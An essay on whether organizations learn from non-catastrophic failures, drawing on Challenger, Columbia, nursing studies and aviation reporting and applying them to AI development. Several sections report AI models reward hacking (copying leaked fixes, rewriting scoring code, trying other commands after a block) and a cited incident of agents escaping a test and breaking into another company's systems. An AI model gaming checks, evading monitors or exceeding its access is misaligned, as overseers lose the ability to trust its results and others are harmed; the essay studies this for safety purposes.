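# Do Institutions Learn from Moderate AI Failures or Come to Accept Them?

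## What it means for an institution to learn from a failure

Engineers, doctors and regulators have learned much of what they know about safety from failures. It is an open question whether AI developers and the governments that oversee them will do the same. If AI advances gradually, they will encounter many failures that do damage without ending in disaster. They might learn from these failures what to repair, or they might come to see each new one as familiar and stop asking what caused it.

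In a gradual takeoff, AI systems pass through many intermediate levels of capability, over months or years, before far exceeding humans. A sudden jump would leave no intermediate systems to learn from. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025 by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains why the difference matters for safety. The company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as a person at all cognitive tasks, as a single discontinuous moment. It therefore thought it cautious to treat even weak systems as if they were dangerous, and at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases its systems step by step and studies what happens,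 a policy it calls iterative deployment.

This is trial and error, and it depends on correcting the errors. Someone has to notice a failure, trace it back far enough, and change something that carries over to the next model before that model is released. OpenAI itself grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected more sharply that the post tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer with that rule would learn only from failures that nobody can dispute. Time may also be short. According to another text on OpenAI's website, the systems of the next few years are expected to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones, and increasingly to drive their own development. Even if progress passes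 through many levels, it can still be too fast for anyone to finish investigating a failure at one level before the next is reached.

The argument for a gradual takeoff therefore depends on sub-catastrophic failures, which cause or nearly cause harm but leave the institutions involved able to respond. An organization may plan a small failure in an unfamiliar area and examine it quickly, which researchers call intelligent failure. It may treat an unplanned failure as a warning shot, a sign of a larger danger that comes early enough to act on. Or it may redefine a departure from its own standard as acceptable because nothing terrible has followed, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.

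### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris, who taught organizational behaviour at Harvard, and his co-author Donald Schön defined learning as the detection and correction of error. *Chris Argyris*, on the education site infed, quotes their 1978 definitions of two kinds of learning. Learning is single-loop when the correction lets an organization carry on with its present policies and objectives, and double-loop when the correction changes the underlying norms, policies and objectives.

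*Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) illustrates single-loop and double-loop learning with a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room cools and off when the room warms. This is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without ever evaluating the setting itself. A thermostat that could also evaluate whether 68 degrees was the right setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

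Most of what an organization learns is single-loop, and Argyris accepted that this kind of learning gets the job done. It falls short when the objectives themselves need examination, or when finding the error would get a person or a department into trouble. He had watched this happen at a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would cure the rivalry. Argyris doubted it but helped them get both. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones had moved inside the new financial system, where they were less visible. The managers who had most resisted discussing the rivalry admitted that it was now more difficult to deal with.

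That is one consultant's account of one client, and *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on his wider theory of why people avoid the second loop. The distinction is safer to use for describing organizations than as a law of how they behave. But there is a close parallel in AI to the newspaper's experience, in which a correction removes the easy errors and hides the rest.

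### A model that cheats on a test

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers create many of these tasks from public software projects that have a known bug and a known fix. A developer restores a project to a version from before the fix and gives the model the bug report. The reward depends on hidden tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The developer wants a correct repair and uses passing the tests as a proxy for it.

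Suppose the developer reset the project to an earlier version but carelessly left its later history in the folder. The model can find the fix there and copy it. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Training reinforces the copying just as it would reinforce a fix the model worked out itself.

In the first loop, the developer finds the leftover history, deletes it and resumes training. This removes one cheat but keeps the rule that a passed test counts as success. Developers should not skip this step, but there is usually another way to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes how its developers set an agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) to search for exploits in training environments they had already cleaned. The agent found many that the developers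 had not observed in training and that their cleanup did not cover, and they repeated the search until it found no more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects cases in which models tried another exploit after the first was blocked. For example, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Rogero concludes that the field does not yet have a fix that is robust to rapidly growing capability.

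The root cause of a failure is the condition that, if left in place, would produce the same type of failure again in another way. Rewarding the model for passing tests, regardless of how it passes them, is a better candidate than the leftover history, which does not meet this definition.

A developer in the second loop would change how it trains and rewards its models. Xiaomi's team also did some of this: it turned the cheating it had seen into training examples, used them at an earlier stage of training, and found that the model's behaviour improved. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers gave two small models arithmetic puzzles and a file that checked the answers, and told them during training that they could cheat by overwriting the check. The models did so nearly every time. When the researchers removed that notice from the prompt, the cheating almost vanished, which suggests that the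 models had learned to exploit a loophole when told of one rather than a general habit of cheating. Two small models and one kind of puzzle are thin evidence for anything larger, but this work revises an assumption about what a reward teaches, which deleting files would leave unchanged.

Depth is harder to judge than this suggests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by an organization that tests advanced models, found OpenAI's model o3 rewriting the code that scored it and looking up answers the scorer had already computed. Asking it to stop did little. In the figures that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of attempts at one task, in 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods the designer had likely intended. Each prompt was tried only 20 times, so the difference between 80 and 95 percent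 is three runs. METR warns against having a second model watch for cheating and penalising the first when it is caught, because the penalty also favours cheating that the monitor cannot see. It leans towards the more modest repair of using the monitor to find the exploit and then patching the scoring code. The penalty looks like the second loop because it changes the training, but it keeps the assumption that the developer will recognise cheating when it happens, and that assumption may be weak.

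### What nurses did about 194 failures

Argyris's distinction does not show how often people choose either loop. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) provides data on this from 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, nearly all of them hospitals chosen for their reputations for excellent nursing. The researchers recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly even though the information needed to avoid the mistake existed. The other 166 were what they called problems, in which a nurse could not do a task as planned because something was missing, broken, late or in the way.

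In 93 percent of those problems, the nurse did only what was needed to carry on with the patient, without telling anyone or looking for a cause. A nurse on a night shift who ran out of clean linen, for instance, took some from another unit. Only 7 percent of responses went further, even though the researchers counted any act that drew attention to the situation. In one of these, a cancer-ward nurse was asked to return a specialised bed that a new colleague had wrongly left on her ward, and she also rang the colleague's manager to explain the mistake, apologising for raising it. Her call changed none of the hospital's rules, so it was still single-loop by Argyris's definition, and the share of double-loop responses was presumably smaller than 7 percent.

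Laziness does not explain this, since nine out of ten of the nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, unpaid, for 45 minutes on average. Most of the problems were also simple. Tucker and Edmondson describe quick workarounds that hide the cause of a problem. Because the nurse borrowed linen from another unit, her patient had clean sheets, there was no incident to record, and the people who stock the linen never heard that it had run out. The other unit was now short, so the problem surfaced there and looked like a new one. These workarounds took 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which was time nobody could spend on causes. Seven of nine nurses interviewed also said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle. Managers who hear of no problems tend to assume there are none, but the study suggests it is more likely that the managers are absent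 or unreceptive.

One hospital supplied about a third of the observation time, and because the figures count responses, they do not show how often the same problem came back. The pattern does fit Edmondson's (2004) broader judgment, in *Learning from failure in health care*, that few health care organizations learn systematically from small mistakes. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), which interviewed Tucker about this research, fatal hospital errors are more likely to come from a chain of minor missteps than from gross negligence.

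An engineer who patches a test environment shortly before a release is somewhat like the nurse who borrows linen. The engineer has one large advantage, because the model's cheating is recorded in a transcript that the developer can search months later, while borrowing linen leaves no trace.

### Five questions to ask of a failure

To tell repair from patching in fields as different as spaceflight and social media, it helps to ask the same things each time.

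1. How deep was the stated cause? An institution can blame a person, a faulty part, or the conditions that made the fault likely.
2. What changed: the output, the process or the standard? A filter on a chatbot's answers changes the output, a new training method changes the process, and a new rule about what may be released changes the standard.
3. Did the failure recur? Recurrence is the return of the same type of failure after a repair was announced, whether at the same organization or another.
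4. Did the standard of the acceptable rise or fall?
5. Did anyone outside check?

A harmless episode from 2026 shows that a developer can find the right cause of a failure, fix it, and still ship the failure again because the next model is already in training. Several versions of ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward signal used in training. The Decoder reports that the signal belonged to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The stated cause was therefore an underlying one, though the diagnosis is OpenAI's own. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the signal and filtered the training data, all of which are changes of process. Goblins then became more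 frequent again in the next model, GPT-5.5, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. For that model OpenAI corrected the output instead, instructing its coding tool never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Strictly, this was not a recurrence, since OpenAI described the repair and the relapse in the same post. Nor did the standard slip, since employees noticed the creatures at once and treated them as a defect.

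The fourth question is the hardest to answer from documents, because people can lower a standard without rewriting it. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that each generation of AI released without catastrophe expands what people consider safe for the next and makes stricter rules harder to argue for. They reason by analogy from three disasters, and acknowledge that such cases show how standards drift but not how often that ends badly. The fifth question is needed because, as they point out, the companies that define the safety tests for advanced AI also conduct and enforce them.

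Outside checks vary in how independent they are. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and gave METR 25 examples, including the 15 that scored highest. METR could confirm that the classifier had flagged real cases, but it relied on OpenAI to run the classifier and share the examples.

All five questions can mislead, especially the third, because a failure can stop recurring by chance. METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of software tasks. If each run independently had that chance of cheating, a tester who watched 100 runs after an ineffective repair would see no cheating about half the time, and one who watched 300 would see none about one time in eight. For rare failures with grave consequences, a year without a recurrence is therefore weak evidence that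 the repair worked.

A rise in reports is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that someone has started looking for failures. When METR read every run of the tasks on which it had spotted cheating, instead of only the runs with suspiciously high scores, it found far more cheating. It also compared two detection methods on the runs of another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method found three cases of cheating, the other found four, and together they found five. A company that switched from the weaker method to both would have seen its count rise by two thirds without any change in the model.

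People can also stop seeing a failure because it has become harder to detect, as happened with the errors at Argyris's newspaper. METR thought it was fortunate that the cheating in 2025 was so blatant, and wrote that if it ever stopped seeing blatant cheating, it would need to check more carefully.

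## NASA and the space shuttle: how known defects became acceptable

People can also stop being alarmed by a failure they still see clearly. On 28 January 1986, NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven, 73 seconds after launch, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Engineers had known for more than four years that gas was damaging these joints in flight, and managers had kept approving launches. Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from this history in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

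Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat. According to the official investigation, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so any damage from it was a defect by the original standard.

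### How the accepted damage grew

Thiokol had evidence in 1977, before the shuttle first flew, that the joint did not work as designed. It filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened slightly where the company's analysis had predicted it would close. Such a gap could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. His branch chief signed two memos with the same message, and the Commission found no reply to either.

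Gas first damaged a primary ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, eroding it by 0.053 inches. NASA did not discuss the damage at the review before the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. A year later, new tests convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not work as a backup, and they reclassified the joint as one where a single leak could destroy the shuttle. NASA's requirements did not allow such a joint, so the agency waived them in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the Commission that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

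Vaughan describes a five-step cycle that NASA repeated: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. NASA went through all five steps in early 1984. Engineers found burned rings in two joints after the February flight, and Thiokol and Marshall opened problem reports. The review then shifted from why the rings were burning to how much they could burn. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and pointed to a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, a margin of about 5 percent. Headquarters accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle flew in April.

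In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found jet-black soot behind a primary ring and, for the first time, evidence that heat had reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol's analysis was 18 pages long when it reached Marshall's review, but headquarters received one page that did not mention temperature. That page described the risk as acceptable, partly because the joint had a backup, and cited the 1984 review in support. NASA had officially stopped relying on the backup two years earlier. Vaughan's central point is that NASA compared new damage at each round with what it had accepted in the previous round, and so came to accept more damage without anyone deciding to relax the standard.

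Thiokol found the worst damage in June 1985, when it took apart a booster from an April flight. In the joint where the case meets the nozzle, the primary ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded 0.171 inches of it, almost twice the calculated maximum. Only the secondary ring had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on flights until engineers resolve a problem or show that it will not happen again. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA blamed the failure on a leak check done at too low a pressure and concluded that the joints between case segments were not affected. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong for one kind of joint, he should have doubted it for the other.

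The repair also made the damage more frequent. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty through which hot gas later reached the rubber. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 pounds, and 88 percent at 200 pounds. Mulloy's reason for the higher pressure was that at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, but he agreed that the test was one cause of the holes.

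By then some of Thiokol's engineers were frightened. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned the vice president of engineering that the company might lose a flight unless it assigned a team to the problem at once. Thiokol set up a task force in August, and in October one of its managers began a progress report with the word "HELP!" In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote the request to close this one, although he was still working on a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but the constraint did not come up at Challenger's review because of it.

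*Power to Explore* recounts that the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that the forecast cold could stop the rings from sealing, but company executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay. Those at the meeting had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage and had seen no pattern. According to the Rogers Commission, three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four flights at 63 degrees or colder. That count covers only the joints between cases, the kind that failed on Challenger. Adding the nozzle joints from the Commission's table raises the warm-weather figure to ten of 20, so the pattern was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. But Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees, far colder than on any earlier flight.

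### Why competent people accepted it

In Barkett and colleagues' summary, Vaughan found that the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe, because the organization had given them information and ways of thinking that supported the belief. She rejected the explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Much of the record fits her account. Managers held reviews, documented the erosion and signed waivers, and Mulloy explained his reasoning to the Commission without apparent embarrassment. They generally followed NASA's rules, but Marshall broke one by not reporting its launch constraint to the next level of management.

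One of three conditions that made the defects easier to accept was production pressure, the push to keep flying on schedule. NASA was trying to raise its flight rate in the mid-1980s, and the Commission found that NASA had asked its contractor to prove a launch was unsafe instead of requiring proof that it was safe.

Another factor was structural secrecy, in which information gets lost without anyone hiding it, because work is divided among groups and each level of management summarises for the next, as Marshall did when it reduced 18 pages to one. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the joints or that Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53 degrees. Structural secrecy explains less about the months before the launch, since Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion in August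 1985. The Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but Thiokol and Marshall had also told headquarters that it was safe to continue flying.

Finally, past success gave NASA false assurance. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette and said NASA lowered its standards "because we got away with it last time". Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every launch had carried a one-in-25 chance of disaster, NASA would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of completing the first 24 safely. Those 24 flights were far too little evidence to show that the risk was acceptable.

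### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a last barrier. In principle, people can learn from it without suffering that harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people often fail to do so because they count the near miss as a success and feel safer. They distinguish this felt risk from the risk calculated from statistics. According to the paper's supplement, one experiment gave participants data on failures but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses, to show how that knowledge affects decisions. The results suggest that it can encourage people to take more risk, although it ought to make a careful person ask how close the failure came.

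The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when near misses produce complacency and when they produce action, using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. In *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the security writer Schneier (2015) quotes their finding that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. The nozzle joint that Thiokol opened in June 1985 could be seen as evidence that the backup ring worked or as a warning that only one ring had protected the crew from an explosion.

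These experiments test individuals who already have the relevant information. They support Vaughan's account of false assurance but have little bearing on how warnings get lost between levels of management. They suggest that better reporting would not have been enough, since a manager who receives a full account of a near miss may still find it reassuring.

### Columbia

NASA did learn from Challenger about the booster joint, which it spent 32 months redesigning and testing before the shuttle flew again. It also moved management of the shuttle to headquarters and created a new safety office there. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA did not give that office the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Between about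 1993 and 2003, the shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA handed some safety oversight to contractors and cut its workforce, which risked organizational forgetting, the loss of knowledge when the people who hold it leave.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. NASA's design requirements prohibited debris from coming off the critical part of the tank, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam came off on most flights. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. While the Rogers Commission was investigating Challenger, the shuttle programme's manager cited a contractor's worries about foam as an example of how well the programme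 handled risk.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced seven losses of foam to one spot, a ramp on the left of the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank. Foam came off there on about one in ten of the 72 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the case without correcting the foam. After the second, in 1990, engineers made small holes in nearby foam to let out trapped gas, a suspected cause that NASA was still studying 13 years later. The third, in 1992, caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed that case by calling the damage an accepted risk, and another by saying that the foam was not a safety issue. Nobody noticed the next two losses until the board had NASA search its old pictures.

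The sixth loss of foam from this spot occurred in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last. The foam struck a booster and left a dent about four inches wide. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before flying again. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of this way, but this time they declined. They asked the tank's engineers to find the root cause by a date after the next launch, and later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight as well. The board concluded that managers had become conditioned to see foam loss as a maintenance problem, a matter of how many tiles to replace between flights.

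NASA had fixed the part that failed in 1986 but had not permanently changed how it treated parts that departed from their design. In Argyris's terms, the new joint was a single-loop repair, and the attempt at double-loop learning did not last. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a weak safety programme, schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected performance had all returned by 2003. It warned that when investigations stop at a technical flaw and an individual's mistake, people fix the part, retrain the person and believe the problem is solved. The board did not blame only NASA, and it told the White House and Congress to take responsibility for their own decisions.

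Columbia is not entirely independent evidence for Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. But the history of the foam is based on photographs, inspections and meeting minutes, and readers can see the pattern in it without adopting her terms.

### From the shuttle to AI companies

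Barkett and colleagues argue that production pressure, false assurance, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight are all present in AI development. They take the last condition mainly from the case of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data led their software to push the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers had overruled its engineers when they raised concerns.

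Barkett and colleagues argue that intense competition among AI companies, along with competition between the United States and China, puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. The companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Their safety researchers often work apart from the people who decide on releases, and may lack the authority to delay a product when they find a problem. Outsiders struggle to check any of this because the expertise needed to evaluate advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

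The resemblance is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases cannot show how often drift ends badly. Investigators documented Challenger, Boeing and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island exhaustively because each ended in disaster. No presidential commission would have investigated an organization that tolerated a similar defect for 30 years without harm. Measuring how often drift ends badly would require choosing a sample of organizations before anyone knew their outcomes.

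The shuttle's history suggests one case that such a sample might include. In March 1984 an engineer at another booster contractor told Mulloy that the Titan rocket, on which Thiokol had based its design, also routinely let gas through the putty to its O-rings. Titan had by then flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. But its joints fitted more tightly, and the engineer thought the shuttle's joints were more likely to fail. An anomaly that is tolerated without harm in one machine can therefore be fatal in a similar one. NASA had already cited Titan's good record as a reason to keep the shuttle's joint.

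Organizations also have to revise standards that turn out to be wrong, and to people inside the organization this can look much like drift. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies' changes to their safety policies could reflect either learning or drift. They propose comparing successive versions of the policies to tell which. Learning should produce revisions that follow new safety information and tighten or clarify the limits, while drift should produce more permissive revisions that follow competitors' moves.

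NASA's record suggests that timing will be a poor guide to whether an institution is learning. Its managers usually accepted more damage after receiving new technical data, such as the test of a ring with 0.095 inches missing and a later one with 0.125 inches missing, so by timing alone they would have appeared to be learning. The direction of the changes is a better guide, since nearly every one allowed more damage than before. The state of the managers' knowledge is also a better guide, because the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. They had measured how much damage a ring could survive in a test, but they did not know what would happen to it in flight.

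## Airlines and rocket launches: where small failures led to fewer accidents

American airlines have learned from small failures better than NASA did, although the system they use exists because of a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was bound for Washington National Airport when high winds forced it to divert to Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still 44 nautical miles out. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude his chart gave for a point about six miles from the airport. The controller expected the crew to keep to the higher minimum altitudes charted for the earlier part of the route. The aircraft hit a mountain ridge 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people aboard died.

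The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes independently of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In a report posted online by the FAA (2022), the NTSB concluded that neither the pilot nor the controller had understood what the other was planning. The captain had noticed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the chart but decided it did not apply to his course. About half an hour earlier, another pilot cleared for the same approach from far out had asked the controller what altitude was safe and landed without trouble.

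Six weeks before the crash, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. They flew at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out without hitting the high ground, and discovered the error only when they reviewed the approach after landing. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed, identifies the airline as United. The crew reported the mistake to the company's new anonymous safety programme. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and afterwards believed that controllers would in future clear flights closer to the airport and watch them on radar. It also asked several of its other pilots to read the chart, and because they all read it correctly, it decided that it didn't need to change its own procedures or recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. This was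 single-loop learning, because it taught pilots to cope with the phrase but left the phrase in use.

NASA says the warning was lost because United had no way to share it with other airlines. That is true of the near miss itself, but the FAA had heard about the underlying problem. According to the NTSB, the US Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. FAA witnesses testified that they knew of no such confusion, but the NTSB rejected their testimony. *Safety through confidentiality*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's profile of a former director of the reporting system, adds that United said it had told the FAA too. The director said the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". Better sharing between airlines might have saved Flight 514, but so might a regulator that acted on complaints.

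The NTSB blamed the crew's decision on unclear procedures and named the FAA's years of inaction as a contributing factor. The FAA then amended its rules to stress that a pilot who is unsure of a clearance must ask at once, and moved to add altitude warnings to controllers' radar. Controllers began telling crews which altitude to maintain before clearing them for an approach. Werfelman (2024), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, also credits the crash with prompting calls for cockpit systems that warn of terrain ahead. These changes raised the standard, so that a clearance that had been routine in 1974 now counted as defective. The United States used to have an air disaster every year or so, according to AOPA, and recently went 15 years without a major crash. No single reform explains that period, which ended when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January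 2025.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA first tried to collect reports of near misses itself, through a programme it opened in the spring of 1975. According to AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient, so the FAA turned to NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to regulate or punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to an early review, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The switch to NASA may not explain the whole difference, because the FAA's deputy administrator had also fought for strong promises of immunity.

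Anyone can file a report, including controllers, flight attendants and mechanics, though airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those received in February 2026. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA protects people who report. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It then removes any other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they describe a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

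The receipt is valuable if the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake in some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA the report within ten days. AOPA says about 42 percent of reports involve no broken rule, so avoiding penalties is not the only motive for reporting.

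Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, as United did in 1974. NASA warns that fear of liability can distort a company's inquiry into its own failures, and that a company may suppress information that would put it at a competitive disadvantage. An outside body has less reason to distort an inquiry or suppress information. Filing a report also makes someone treat a near miss as a failure. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggested that people often do not do this by themselves.

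When a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) points to a hazard, ASRS sends an alert to whoever can fix it. For example, after pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, ASRS sent an alert, and the plant eventually turned the mirrors. ASRS cannot order such a change and does not issue formal recommendations.

It is hard to measure how much good the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has done. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, and credits ASRS with helping to bring about the rule against idle conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but it also states that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. Because the reports are voluntary, they do not show how common a hazard is. The number of alerts is also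 hard to interpret. NASA issued one for every 11 reports in the system's first quarter and one for every 246 in February 2026, perhaps because most reports now describe familiar hazards, or perhaps because analysts have less time for each one. AOPA reported in 2018 that the system's budget had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports kept breaking records.

### Small losses and intelligent failures

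The management scholar Sim Sitkin made a general case for failures of this size in *Learning Through Failure* (1992), where he called it the strategy of small losses. Success makes an organization reliable but also complacent, he argued, and gives it little reason to experiment. A large failure gets attention but makes people defend themselves. A small one can get attention without that threat, so an organization should be willing to incur some small losses deliberately. He called a failure intelligent if it met five conditions:

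1. It results from a thoughtfully planned action.
2. The outcome was uncertain beforehand.
3. Its scale is modest.
4. People carry out the action and respond to the result quickly.
5. It happens in an area familiar enough for people to learn from it.

In *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (2011), Edmondson, one of the two researchers who watched the nurses, distinguished preventable failures, in which people depart from a process known to work; complex failures, in which familiar things combine in an unfamiliar way; and intelligent failures, which come from experiments in new territory. The near miss at Dulles was not an intelligent failure, since nobody had planned it. Flight 514 was a complex failure that combined an ambiguous phrase, a captain who did not ask what it meant, and a chart whose side view left out the high ground, each survivable on its own. Most of what airlines learn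 through ASRS comes from preventable and complex failures, so their record is better evidence for reporting near misses than for failing on purpose.

AI developers come closer to what Sitkin had in mind when they release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then to some customers, and finally to everyone. Such a release is planned and its outcome is uncertain, but it meets the first two conditions only if the developer has decided beforehand what to look for and what result would make it stop.

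The scale is modest while only testers have the model, but at general release every customer receives the same model, and any flaw in it, at once. A developer that publishes the model for download cannot recall the copies. An agent that can act on the internet may also harm people who never agreed to take part in the test, even while it has few users.

Developers can often respond quickly to a model's bad output by changing its instructions or withdrawing it. Changing how they train models takes longer, and the next model may already be in training, as it was when OpenAI found the source of the goblins. A staged release can therefore let developers respond to the output as quickly as Sitkin's fourth condition requires, but not to its cause.

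Familiarity is the condition that staged releases are most likely to lack. Sitkin wanted failures to happen in an area that people understood well enough to interpret them, which limits how unfamiliar Edmondson's new territory can be. A developer who sees a model cheat on a coding test understands the test but may not understand why the model cheated, or whether a more capable model will cheat in the same way.

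Edmondson's categories also show why not every AI failure should be called an experiment. If a developer leaves a project's later history in a training environment, a model can copy the answer from it. Once other developers have described this mistake, it is a preventable failure, and a developer that calls it an intelligent failure is excusing it.

### The evidence from accident records

Accident rates fell steeply as U.S. airlines gained experience. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces figures showing that, between the late 1950s and the early 1980s, United's rate fell from 11.5 to 4.5 accidents per million departures and American's from 24.8 to 3.8. Aircraft and radar also improved over those years, so the falling rates alone do not show that the airlines learned from their failures.

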